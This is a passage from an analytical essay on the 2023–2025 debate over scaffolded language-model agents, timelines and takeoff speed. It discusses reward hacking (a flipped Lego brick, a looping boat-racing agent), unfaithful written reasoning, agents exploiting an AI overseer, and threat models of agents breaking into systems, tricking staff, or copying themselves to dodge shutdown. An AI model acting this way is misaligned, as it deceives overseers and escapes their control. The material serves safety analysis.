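But a quick first version is weak evidence about how long a reliable one will take. Herd acknowledged that the existing agents were limited and error-prone, and presented the argument as a prediction. One forecast was that within a year the internet would be full of agents "thinking" and acting. In a comment written after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, Herd said progress had been "a bit slower" than expected.

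The second premise is that the faculties strengthen one another. Herd's example was an agent trying to order a hairbrush. If the order fails, executive function can identify which part of the task went wrong, and the agent can use that as a search term for its episodic memory. If the problem was the checkout page, the search finds earlier orders from similar websites. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush at all, the search finds occasions when a shop used another name for one. Memory also helps the agent use tools, because the agent can look up which tool worked on a similar problem.

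To see how large this effect could be, suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the task only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). A checker that repairs half of the errors raises the reliability of each step to 97.5% and the success rate to 8%. A memory that prevents half of the errors would do the same on its own. With both, each step succeeds 98.75% of the time and the whole task succeeds 28% of the time. So the memory adds about 7 percentage points to the success rate without the checker, and 20 with it.

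This only works if the checker is usually right. In Shinn and colleagues' experiment on hard programming problems, GPT-4 scored higher only with both tests and written self-criticism. That gives the premise some support, although the gain was only four problems out of 50.

Herd also thought the combination would let an agent decide when to stop and think. A person about to cross a rickety bridge may spend a long time predicting what could happen, remembering similar bridges or looking for another way over. Herd sketched a rule that would make an agent do the same. The agent adds the expected reward and the time pressure, subtracts the risk, and keeps thinking while the total is below 5. If the reward is 7, the risk 6 and the time pressure 1, the total is 2, so the agent gathers more information. If it finds that the planks are sound and lowers its estimate of the risk to 2, the total rises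 to 6 and it crosses. Herd conceded that the numbers were arbitrary, but thought people's decision rules were too.

The third premise is that many people could work on scaffolds. Only a few companies could afford to train a model like GPT-4, but anyone who could program could write a scaffold and pay for each call to the model. Fortune (2023) reported that Nakajima's original BabyAGI didn't carry out the actions it proposed, and that several developers soon built versions that did. Users posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, and others had agents research products or write and debug software. Herd expected hobbyists and businesses of every size to contribute, adding to the progress from better models.

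Herd saw two problems with this. Calls to the best models are slow and expensive, which might delay the work or push developers towards designs that people couldn't read. And if anyone can build a capable agent, as the argument for short timelines assumes, anyone can also give it a harmful goal. Herd thought attackers would have the advantage over defenders, and that preventing disaster would eventually require global monitoring strict enough to break all encryption.

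Herd gave no date, but concluded that adding these faculties to the models of 2023 probably wouldn't produce an AI that could end humanity, though it would bring such an AI sooner.

### Why takeoff might be gradual

Herd predicted a gradual takeoff in the later comment, a prediction absent from the April posts. Herd expected "subhuman AGI" soon, meaning roughly a system that can attempt most kinds of task but does many of them worse than a person. A relatively slow rise to AI far beyond human ability would follow. Herd thought this sequence would improve the chances of solving alignment in time, but didn't explain in the comment why the rise should be slow.

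Cotton-Barratt's essay argues that human level is a special point for an AI that learns by predicting what people write. Such a model gets better at physics by getting better at reproducing what physicists would say. Once it does that well, it has little left to gain from the same source. The essay responds to a common argument that human ability is not a special point on the scale, so an AI that improves quickly up to human level will probably keep going at the same rate.

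Cotton-Barratt made this more exact by defining two limits. The first, WText, is the best predictor trainable on all existing text with a realistic amount of computing power. The second, WOmega, is a perfect predictor of human writing, including what people would have written in worlds slightly different from ours. Real models approximate WText, which approximates WOmega. Even WOmega would be a poor guide to radically new technology, because a text describing such technology would more likely be fiction or a mistake than a report from a more advanced civilisation.

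A commenter objected, following Yudkowsky, that perfect prediction of human text would require superhuman intelligence. Some of the text is also not the product of human thought. If a web page lists the output of a statistics program, a model has to do the calculations without running the program to predict the numbers. Cotton-Barratt answered that the essay was about the rate of progress. Models might pass human level, but they would need other methods, which would probably be somewhat slower.

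The essay describes two such methods. Developers can train a model on tasks where success is easy to measure, such as winning at chess. They can also use a scaffold to let the model reflect, train the next model on the improved answers, and repeat. Cotton-Barratt guessed that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of human progress. Even this "slow, boring path" could eventually yield centuries of progress in a year.

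So the fourth premise implies that progress would slow near human level but not stop there, and it holds only while models get most of their abilities from imitation. The premise became weaker from late 2024, as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task even if a person would have done it differently.

Cotton-Barratt had a further reason to expect several years of upheaval before AI went far beyond people. The essay compares language models to a huge workforce of experts who are slightly drunk and working from home. They cost about $0.60 an hour at GPT-4's mid-2023 prices. They could soon give useful advice or write software, because occasional mistakes are tolerable in that work. Original research and running an organisation are harder for workers who make such mistakes. Cotton-Barratt expected teams of people and AI to do best at both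 for some time, and guessed that full automation was 5 to 15 years away. In that scenario, AI would change much of the economy before it could improve itself without help.

### Christiano's overhang argument

Christiano's July 2023 post discussed how much ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, should publish about the agents it built for its tests. Publishing might help other people build better agents, but Christiano argued that this would do little harm and might even be beneficial.

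Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, there would be a large overhang. Christiano compared neglected agents to dry tinder. Working on agents before investment rose would leave fewer easy improvements to make afterward.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would give back about half a day later. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves and governments take the issue more seriously. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day relative to a day now, the net effect is:

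net value = r × v − 1

With Christiano's figures this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. The result changes quickly with either number:

| Days returned later (r) | A later day is worth the same (v = 1) | Twice as much (v = 2) | Four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano considered any value of r from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. It could also be negative if success with agents attracted more money to AI and so sped up later progress. If the world lost another quarter of a day later (r = −0.25) and v was 2, the net value would be −1.5. The average of r over all kinds of AI progress must be zero, because speeding everything up by a day brings everything forward by a day. Christiano expected a higher figure for agents because so few people were working on them. On v, he thought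 one day of policy work in 2023 was worth much more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times. One counterargument is that the most useful policy research comes from people who would do it anyway, however capable AI becomes. In that case v would be closer to 1 and the trade would be bad.

These figures are guesses, so the calculation is mainly useful for identifying what the conclusion depends on. It also separates the effect on timelines from the effect on takeoff. When r is 0.5, general AI still arrives half a day sooner overall, because the early period, when AI is weak, shrinks by a full day and the late period grows by half a day. Better agents therefore both shorten timelines and make takeoff more gradual.

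Christiano applied similar reasoning to the past. He thought the risk today would be lower if a larger research community had spent $250 million to train GPT-4 in 2012, using more, slower computers. Further progress would have required enormous spending, which companies would have struggled to fund and governments could have regulated more easily.

The calculation leaves out any difference in safety between agents and other kinds of AI. Christiano thought agents were safer, so he tentatively judged faster progress on them to be good on balance. He did not recommend speeding up agents as a safety strategy, since companies would do the work anyway. He was much more confident that publishing test results was good, and guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any faster progress. He thought that if GPT-4 could already transform the world with the right scaffold,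 the most important thing would be to notice this and slow the training of stronger models.

### Readable steps and goals in English

Christiano thought agents were safer for several reasons. A system like Auto-GPT pursues a goal by taking steps that a person who understood the goal would approve of, because its model has learned from human writing. Its developers don't have to turn the goal into a number and train the system to maximise it. With a good scaffold, a system can also reach a given level of ability using a weaker model, which Christiano thought was less likely to deceive its developers during training. Finally, people can read the steps and intervene between them.

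Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to turn the red brick upside down. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing. With a language agent, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued, the developer can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model has enough common sense not to treat turning a brick over as success.

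A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Other researchers trained an agent to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A language agent with the goal of opening chests can work out that extra keys are useless. Its goals and plans are also stored in its memory as English sentences, so a person or another program can check them for signs of danger.

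Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then estimated how much this would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe in which people lose control of AGI. They began with figures from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which four conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. The percentage for each condition assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With smaller reductions |
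|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Elsewhere Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the reduction as about tenfold, but their two examples reduce the risk about 200-fold and 5-fold. The examples differ only in the numbers they assign to "very substantially" and "moderately". The estimates also assume that developers will widely adopt agents of this kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded that if these agents did worse than ones trained by reinforcement learning, as they might on tasks that require practice, companies would have a reason to invest in reinforcement learning instead.

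The more basic worry is that the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it would struggle to pursue them in secret. They argued that nobody tells the model its answers control an agent, and that its weights don't change during use, so it would have to store any long-term plan in a memory that people can read. The first point is weaker than the second, because a capable model could infer that it was controlling something from the prompts in ReAct and Auto-GPT, which contained a goal, past actions and the available commands. As a further safeguard, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested having a trusted model such as GPT-4 grade each plan and block the dangerous ones.

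An experiment by Turpin and colleagues raised another doubt. When a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude sometimes wrote reasoning that supported that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and didn't get the same result. They also argued that an agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints, though the web pages an agent reads might contain them.

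Cotton-Barratt agreed that agents could be unusually transparent, but only if their ability to pursue goals came from the scaffold. In that case, the goals and subgoals exist as text that people can read and change. If developers instead trained the whole system to succeed at long tasks, it might acquire goals that nobody wrote down and have a reason to misreport its thoughts. The essay therefore recommends training models to be honest and helpful at each step, and avoiding intensive training for success at whole tasks.

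Competition was the obvious obstacle, because training a whole system for results often works better than designing it by hand. Christiano guessed that agents relying only on written reasoning would not be competitive at human level. He expected developers to use scaffolds to produce better answers and then train the model to give those answers directly. He hoped they would reward steps that a human overseer judged sensible, whatever the results, but Oliver Habryka, replying to the post, expected them to reward results.

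Herd also warned that agents could misinterpret a goal written in English or lose track of it among their subgoals, and that continued learning might cause them to drift away from it. People would also have to choose the goal well. One proposal at the time was "reducing suffering", which an agent could achieve by painlessly killing everyone who might suffer.

### Why failures might come early and in public

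A reader of Herd's first post imagined a future version of Auto-GPT that broke into a supercomputer, or tricked a company's IT staff by email, while doing an ordinary task. Every step of its plan would require a call to OpenAI's model. Once OpenAI noticed, it could stop the agent by blocking the account. To cause a global catastrophe, the agent would first have to take control of OpenAI's systems. An agent like this could do enough damage to frighten governments into acting while remaining easy to switch off.

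Herd had thought the same on first seeing Auto-GPT, and also expected people to be alarmed when they could read an agent's reasoning. ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT that someone had instructed to destroy humanity, was already an example. Mowshowitz connected early failures with the overhang. If it was this easy to build an agent that could do serious damage, he wanted things to go wrong as soon as possible, while the damage would be limited.

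The argument depends on the agent having no other model to use. The same reader pointed out that an agent running on an open model, which anyone can download, would have no stop button and could copy itself to other computers and avoid attention. Herd noted that people could already run such models at home, some of them without any ethical training, and that the models would improve. Another commenter asked whether anyone could tell that Auto-GPT was responsible for an attack. If investigators blamed human hackers, the public would learn nothing about agents from the attack.

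### Why the conclusions don't follow from one another

Short timelines do not imply a gradual takeoff. People easily confuse timelines with takeoff speed, partly because of the term "slow takeoff". In *‘Slow’ takeoff is a terrible term for ‘maybe even faster takeoff, actually’*, Raemon recalls having long assumed that it meant a takeoff that took more calendar time. Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both longer timelines and a smoother takeoff.

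Herd's reasons for expecting short timelines could even be reasons to expect a more sudden takeoff. If a programmer can add a missing faculty in three days, an agent's abilities may jump in that time. In the 100-step example, adding a memory to an agent that already has a checker raises its success rate from 8% to 28%. Work on scaffolds can also make the effect of each new model more abrupt, because developers with a good scaffold ready can put a stronger model into it on the day the model is released.

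Computing power raises a similar problem for OpenAI's view that an early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely. If general AI came within a few years, companies might still be able to buy many times more chips to run or improve it, which would be a large overhang. Premises 1 to 3 therefore don't settle how fast takeoff would be. The case for a gradual takeoff depends on Cotton-Barratt's slowdown and on how much of the overhang developers use up before general AI arrives.

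A gradual takeoff also doesn't guarantee useful warnings. People could miss the failures, blame them on something else or draw the wrong lesson. The failures also might not be small. Christiano argued in 2018 that an AI slightly less capable than a superintelligence would give its owner almost as much military power.

In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Herd considered how people would react. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023, some prominent sceptics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts, began to take the dangers of AI more seriously. But Herd feared a repeat of what happened with climate change, where about half of the American public became more sceptical even as the evidence grew and experts converged. Herd thought researchers could make this more likely by overstating their certainty or treating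 their audience as stupid.

Christiano expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of what AI systems could do, unless there was a major accident such as an AI taking over a data centre. This was one of his reasons for publishing test results.

A short takeoff, even a smooth one, would also limit the time to act on a warning. Tom Davidson's model predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. If a clear failure came halfway through those three years, governments would have about 18 months to agree on a response before AI could do every job.

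## 2023 to 2024: the first agents fail, and critics dispute the argument

In mid-April 2023, when Auto-GPT was the number one project on the code-sharing site GitHub, Zvi Mowshowitz looked for things it had accomplished and found almost nothing. Some users said it was a quick way to do market research. Most of the other successes were tasks that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already do with a person prompting them.

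### How Auto-GPT failed

Users complained that the agent went off on tangents or got stuck repeatedly choosing "do_nothing", a command that has no effect. One user spent several days giving Auto-GPT and BabyAGI tasks that looked easy for a language model, such as writing blog posts from a list or book chapters from an outline. The agents lost track of the task in a way that GPT-4 did not in a chat. The user concluded that their own hints, corrections and second tries had contributed more to those chats than they had realised. Herd had expected scaffolds to provide this help, but the first ones did so badly.

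The agents got stuck in loops because a model's output depends only on its weights and context window, apart from chance. If an action fails and the next prompt contains no clear record of the failure, the model receives nearly the same text as before and will probably choose the same action. A record of several identical attempts can also make another repeat more likely, because language models tend to continue patterns. Agents lost track of their goals in a similar way. Each result suggested further subtasks, which after a few rounds took up more of the prompt than the original request.

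Loops were also expensive. OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of output for the standard version of GPT-4, which had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. A call with 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of output cost about 29 cents, so 50 such calls cost about $14, whether or not the agent made progress.

Christiano, who broadly favoured work on agents, thought Auto-GPT and similar tools had become popular before they worked. He expected general-purpose scaffolds to matter less in practice than the tedious work of fitting a model to a particular job.

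### How errors add up

An agent can fail at most long tasks even if it rarely makes a mistake. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it catches and repairs four in five of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 5% to 1% per step, and it completes the task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

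| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task | Longest task with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

An agent that is right 90% of the time would look useless for most work, while one that is right 99% of the time would look impressive. Agents could therefore seem to arrive suddenly even if their error rate fell steadily, and a bad failure at a long task doesn't show that success is far away.

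The benefit of checking depends on the checker leaving correct steps alone. Suppose it still repairs four in five errors, but also mistakes 4% of the correct steps for errors and spoils them. The error rate per step is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 4.8%, and the 20-step task succeeds 37% of the time, barely more often than with no checker. Reflexion had this problem when Shinn and colleagues removed its tests and it began to change programs that already worked. Auto-GPT was at similar risk because it used one model both to act and to judge the result.

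The formula also assumes that errors are independent slips, but some are not. If half of all 20-step tasks contain one step that the model cannot do, and it never fails at anything else, it gets 97.5% of steps right on average but completes only half of the tasks, and retrying the others does not help. A checker could report the failure, but the agent could not correct it. Much of the argument about Auto-GPT was about whether its errors were slips or steps it could not do.

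### Ruthenis's objection and the replies

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thought the errors were mostly of the second kind. Under Herd's first post, Ruthenis argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to understand its situation and pursue a goal, even a minimal scaffold should be enough to show it. A general intelligence inside Auto-GPT would notice what the loop let it do and learn to use it, however clumsy the prompts were. Tinkering might make the agent somewhat more useful, but Ruthenis didn't expect it to produce a new kind of ability.

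Ruthenis concluded from this that if a new model fails in the first crude scaffold someone thinks of, people can "probably relax about that specific model entirely", and that if larger and larger models keep failing in the same way, the whole architecture is probably safe. Ruthenis thought GPT-4 was failing much as GPT-2 or GPT-3 would have.

The rule was based on Ruthenis's view that whatever thinking a language model does takes place inside forward passes, the runs of the network's calculations that each produce one token. Ruthenis considered the "thoughts" Auto-GPT writes down a separate and much weaker process. Herd replied that linking one thought to the next is vital to human intelligence. The chain-of-thought results are some evidence for Herd's view. LaMDA's score on maths problems more than doubled when it wrote out its reasoning but stayed about the same when it wrote dots instead,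 so the content of the written steps helped, at least in arithmetic.

Other commenters disputed the claim that a crude scaffold is a fair test. One had found that the arrangement of prompts affected how well ChatGPT could run long games of Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes a world and the players say what they do. With no memory system, ChatGPT soon forgot the earlier story. It did much better when the commenter asked for a summary each time the context window filled up and started again from that summary, but each restart lost detail. The commenter then used a second copy of the model only to trim the transcript after every exchange, keeping whatever was most recent or most important, and the game ran more smoothly than it had with summaries.

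Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, gave a reason to expect this. GPT-4 can't improve its skills in response to new facts that don't fit in its context window, so the design of whatever compensates for this limit may be crucial. Roger Dearnaley predicted that a model would do much better if its developers trained it for use in a scaffold, just as ChatGPT was a better chatbot than the GPT-3 model it came from. Seven months later he wrote that this had turned out to be true. Developers had also found that they could train a second model on a scaffolded agent's output to do the same things without the scaffold.

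Herd's main reply was that the test had come too early. Herd wrote that there is a big difference between "doesn't work after a couple weeks" and "doesn't work". Herd agreed that fixing faults such as the loops wouldn't turn GPT-4 into a dangerous general intelligence, but asked what would happen once the improved scaffolds were running GPT-6.

Ruthenis's rule is too strong. By the arithmetic above, two models with the same kinds of ability could perform very differently in the same crude scaffold if one made a tenth as many slips. GPT-4 could therefore fail "in the same way" as GPT-2 and still be closer to success. But Ruthenis does identify a weak point in Herd's case. Scaffolds get more out of abilities that a model already has, and in April 2023 nobody had shown that GPT-4 had enough of them.

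### Would developers train on whole tasks instead?

In July, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection in reply to Christiano's post on sharing test results. Christiano had described agents as language models that each solve a task a person can understand and pass on their results in a form a person can read. Habryka doubted that this description fit existing systems, and doubted even more that it would fit later ones.

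Habryka distinguished good prompting, which clearly helped, from real decomposition, in which a program hands part of a problem to a separate model call and passes the answer back. Habryka had looked for some time for an uncontrived task where decomposition beat a single well-written prompt, and had not found any. Codex, OpenAI's programming model, didn't seem to work by combining human-like steps either. It wrote most programs in one go, faster than Habryka could type. Training on human ratings already favoured short answers, which pushed models to do more of their planning internally.

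Habryka expected the next step to be end-to-end training. Developers would put models into complicated, game-like environments and reward them for succeeding at the whole task. Such training changes a model in whatever way improves the result and does nothing to keep the intermediate steps readable. Habryka thought this was the fastest route to capable agents and "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone who wanted to check or align them.

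Christiano agreed that elaborate agents had so far added little to what chain of thought and simple tool use could do. But he saw the field moving towards systems that imitate human steps and combine them, and he guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He offered three predictions:

- The gap between answering at once and using chain of thought, tools or decomposition would keep growing.
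- There was a 50% chance that decomposition into separate calls, each with only part of the context, would clearly help by about as much as chain of thought had.
- Models trained end to end would still write steps that looked understandable, break tasks into understandable pieces and use tools made for people.

Habryka predicted instead that end-to-end training would make a big difference to performance, and that written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to what a model was doing.

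A commenter in the thread offered Voyager as a counterexample to Habryka's claim about decomposition. Voyager could not have played Minecraft without its control loop, and Wang and colleagues had shown that removing its parts made it worse. The commenter also argued that training is expensive, so for many tasks somebody would build a passable scaffold before any company trained a model for them. Habryka accepted the example but wondered how much of this was just an "access gap", with people outside OpenAI writing scaffolds because they couldn't retrain GPT-4. Habryka guessed that if OpenAI had wanted a Minecraft player, it would have used a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

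Economic pressure favoured Habryka's side. Another reader argued that once an agent can compete with people in many kinds of work, developers will have a huge incentive to improve it by any available method, including methods that destroy its transparency. *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, had made the related point that general methods that exploit more computing power tend eventually to beat designs based on human ideas about thinking. Christiano himself expected this lesson to apply strongly to systems trained end to end.

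Christiano hoped that developers would reward steps an overseer approved of. A commenter pointed out that if the overseer is another language model, an agent that needs a high approval rate might learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes. This would be a new form of the reward problem that language agents were supposed to avoid.

Developers did turn to training on whole tasks from late 2024. If Habryka was right, capable agents might come just as early as Herd expected, but other premises of 2023 would be weaker. Hobbyists would contribute less, since few could afford the training. The slowdown that Cotton-Barratt expected near human level would be less likely, and people would have less reason to trust what an agent wrote about its plans.

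### Measuring what a scaffold adds

By late 2023 researchers were measuring what agents could do instead of relying on anecdotes about Auto-GPT. In August, Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested four agents, built on GPT-4 or Claude, on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

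That December, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to put the gains from many different methods on one scale. Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the method. If a plain model trained with compute C scores S(C), and a method raises that score to S*, the gain g satisfies S(gC) = S*. For example, if a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a plain model of the same type would need eight times the training compute to reach 50%, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 8.

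Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of method: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training a method needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

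The training compute of leading models was growing roughly fourfold each year, and at that pace a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. That would be a considerable overhang, and it would be available to far more people than the few companies that could train a leading model, as Herd's third premise requires. But Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. Each figure applied to the benchmark that a method's inventors had chosen, and the gains don't simply multiply, because two methods may correct the same mistakes.

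In October 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench, a more direct test based on software engineering. It contains 2,294 real problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a change that makes the relevant tests pass without seeing those tests. Claude 2 solved about 2% when given the report and some files selected by a search.

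In 2024 an overlapping team, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, built *SWE-agent*. They reasoned that programs designed for human programmers work badly for language models, so they gave the model a small set of commands designed for it. The model could search the project and get a short list of matches, view a file 100 lines at a time, and edit a range of lines. If an edit contained a syntax error, the scaffold rejected it and showed the model the error. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems. The best earlier system, which could not run commands or react to results, had solved 3.8%.

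They also varied one feature at a time on a subset of 300 problems, always with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0% |
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No rejection of faulty edits | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
| No special search command | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |

This is good evidence that the details of a scaffold matter. A badly designed search command was worse than none, because the agent would page through every match and use up its budget and context window. The scaffold improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance, but even the best version failed at more than four in five of these problems.

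*AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), was more critical. It compared several elaborate agents for HumanEval, the set of programming problems that Reflexion had done so well on, with very simple alternatives. One ran the model again if its program failed the example tests included in the problem. Another did the same but made the model's choices slightly more random on each attempt. A third began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only after a failure.

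None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than the second of these simple methods. Reflexion cost over 50% more to run, and LATS, which searches through a tree of possible solutions and reflects on its failures, cost more than 50 times as much. Researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that came mostly from making several attempts and using a test to choose between them. Kapoor and colleagues found another kind of false progress on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The leading agent contained instructions its developers had written for the particular tasks in the benchmark.

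These results are compatible because the tasks differ. HumanEval problems are short functions that take little planning, while SWE-bench requires an agent to find the relevant code in a large project. Information from outside the model, such as a failed test or an error message about a faulty edit, helped in both cases. There was much less evidence for Herd's second premise, that memory, planning and self-monitoring would greatly strengthen one another.

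### Do language models generalise enough?

In December 2023, Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* broadened the objection. Optimists had been arguing that language models show no sign of secretly plotting towards their own goals, and that their training couldn't make them do so. Ruthenis agreed, but saw this as a limit on what the models could become. People, the only known general intelligences, can plan privately, weigh the effects of possible actions and deceive one another. If language models can't do this, they are not "AGI-complete", meaning that scaling them up will never produce AGI. Ruthenis thought developers could make them a thousand times larger and they still wouldn't end the world or autonomously invent new scientific fields.

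In this view, the same limit keeps the models safe and makes them less capable than people, so anyone who removes it to make them more capable also removes the safety. The change might look so small that developers would still think of the system as a language model with some scaffolding and "a tiny tweak", and could fail to notice that their old evidence no longer applied.

If Ruthenis was right, the gradual path that Herd and Christiano hoped for would be of little use. Years of experience with clumsy agents would teach people only about those agents, and the first real AGI could still take everyone by surprise. Fixing early failures might even do harm if it convinced people that they understood the danger.

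One commenter replied that a powerful agent might be able to automate research while doing its complicated planning in written language, which people could read, rather than inside a forward pass. The commenter put the chance of this at around 15%. Another thought it was much higher, citing Davidson and colleagues' estimates and theoretical work showing that a longer chain of thought lets a model solve problems that a single forward pass can't. A third agreed that such agents would be far easier to control, but pointed out that developers weren't on course to make written reasoning reliably match what the model was doing.

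Ruthenis conceded that some clever scaffold might work, but guessed that it would take so much computation that a new architecture would reach AGI first. Herd disagreed, and estimated that modest improvements to episodic memory and executive function would reach AGI with perhaps ten times as many model calls as ordinary prompting. Neither gave a calculation. Ruthenis called the guess a hunch, based partly on Auto-GPT's failures.

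The writer Sarah Constantin had made a more specific case in April 2023. Constantin accepted that a sufficiently powerful AI with goals would threaten humanity, but argued that such an AI would need two abilities that language models lacked. It would have to predict the effects of its actions using a causal model of the world, and keep the same goal when its understanding of the world changed. Constantin didn't expect either ability in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s, partly because companies had no strong financial reason to solve these problems. Mowshowitz thought companies plainly did have a strong financial reason, since a real agent would be enormously valuable. He also expected that several years of tinkering with scaffolds could make an agent's goal about as stable as a person's.

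Planning puzzles were a cleaner test of whether models could generalise. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues gave GPT-4 block-stacking problems much like the ones Soar's programmers had used, and it solved about a third. When they replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words but left the logic unchanged, GPT-4 solved almost none. It had evidently relied more on familiar descriptions of blocks than on the rules in the prompt.

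In 2024 Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a scaffold in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A conventional program checked each plan and listed its faults, and GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times. Its success rate rose to 82% on the ordinary problems but only to about 10% on the disguised ones, because there it rarely proposed anything close to a workable plan. The checker therefore helped mainly when GPT-4 could already produce roughly workable plans. The results matched Herd's view on the ordinary problems and Ruthenis's on the disguised ones.

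A similar dispute arose over ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, solved fewer than one in ten when asked directly. In June, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, kept those that reproduced the examples, and got 50% right on the public test set. Supporters of scaffolding could say that the model already had the ability. Chollet saw the method as a promising hybrid in which the search made up for what the language model lacked. The method also depended on examples to check each program against, which an agent running a business or a research project usually won't have.

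That same month the forum writer eggsyntax argued that this question should largely decide people's timelines. AGI could be close if language models can reason in unfamiliar situations, either alone or with scaffolds, but otherwise it probably requires a new idea. Herd replied that the evidence lengthened expected timelines, but not enough to dismiss very short ones. Herd argued that researchers had tried only the most obvious scaffolds, and that any of several other routes might be enough. Herd wouldn't describe these routes publicly for fear of helping developers build AGI sooner, so others couldn't judge whether they would work.

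## From late 2024: agent skills are trained into the models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest maths students in US high schools, GPT-4o solved 1.8 problems on average and o1 solved 11.1, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Earlier models could already write chains of thought, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed. In 2023, programmers wrote scaffolds such as Reflexion to get this behaviour.

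### How rewards teach a model to check its work

OpenAI didn't publish its algorithm. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own method in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In outline, training of this kind repeats four steps:

1. Pick a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution.
2. Have the model attempt it several times. The attempts differ because the choice of each token is partly random.
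3. Score each attempt, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group. In a simple version, attempt i with reward rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

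If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

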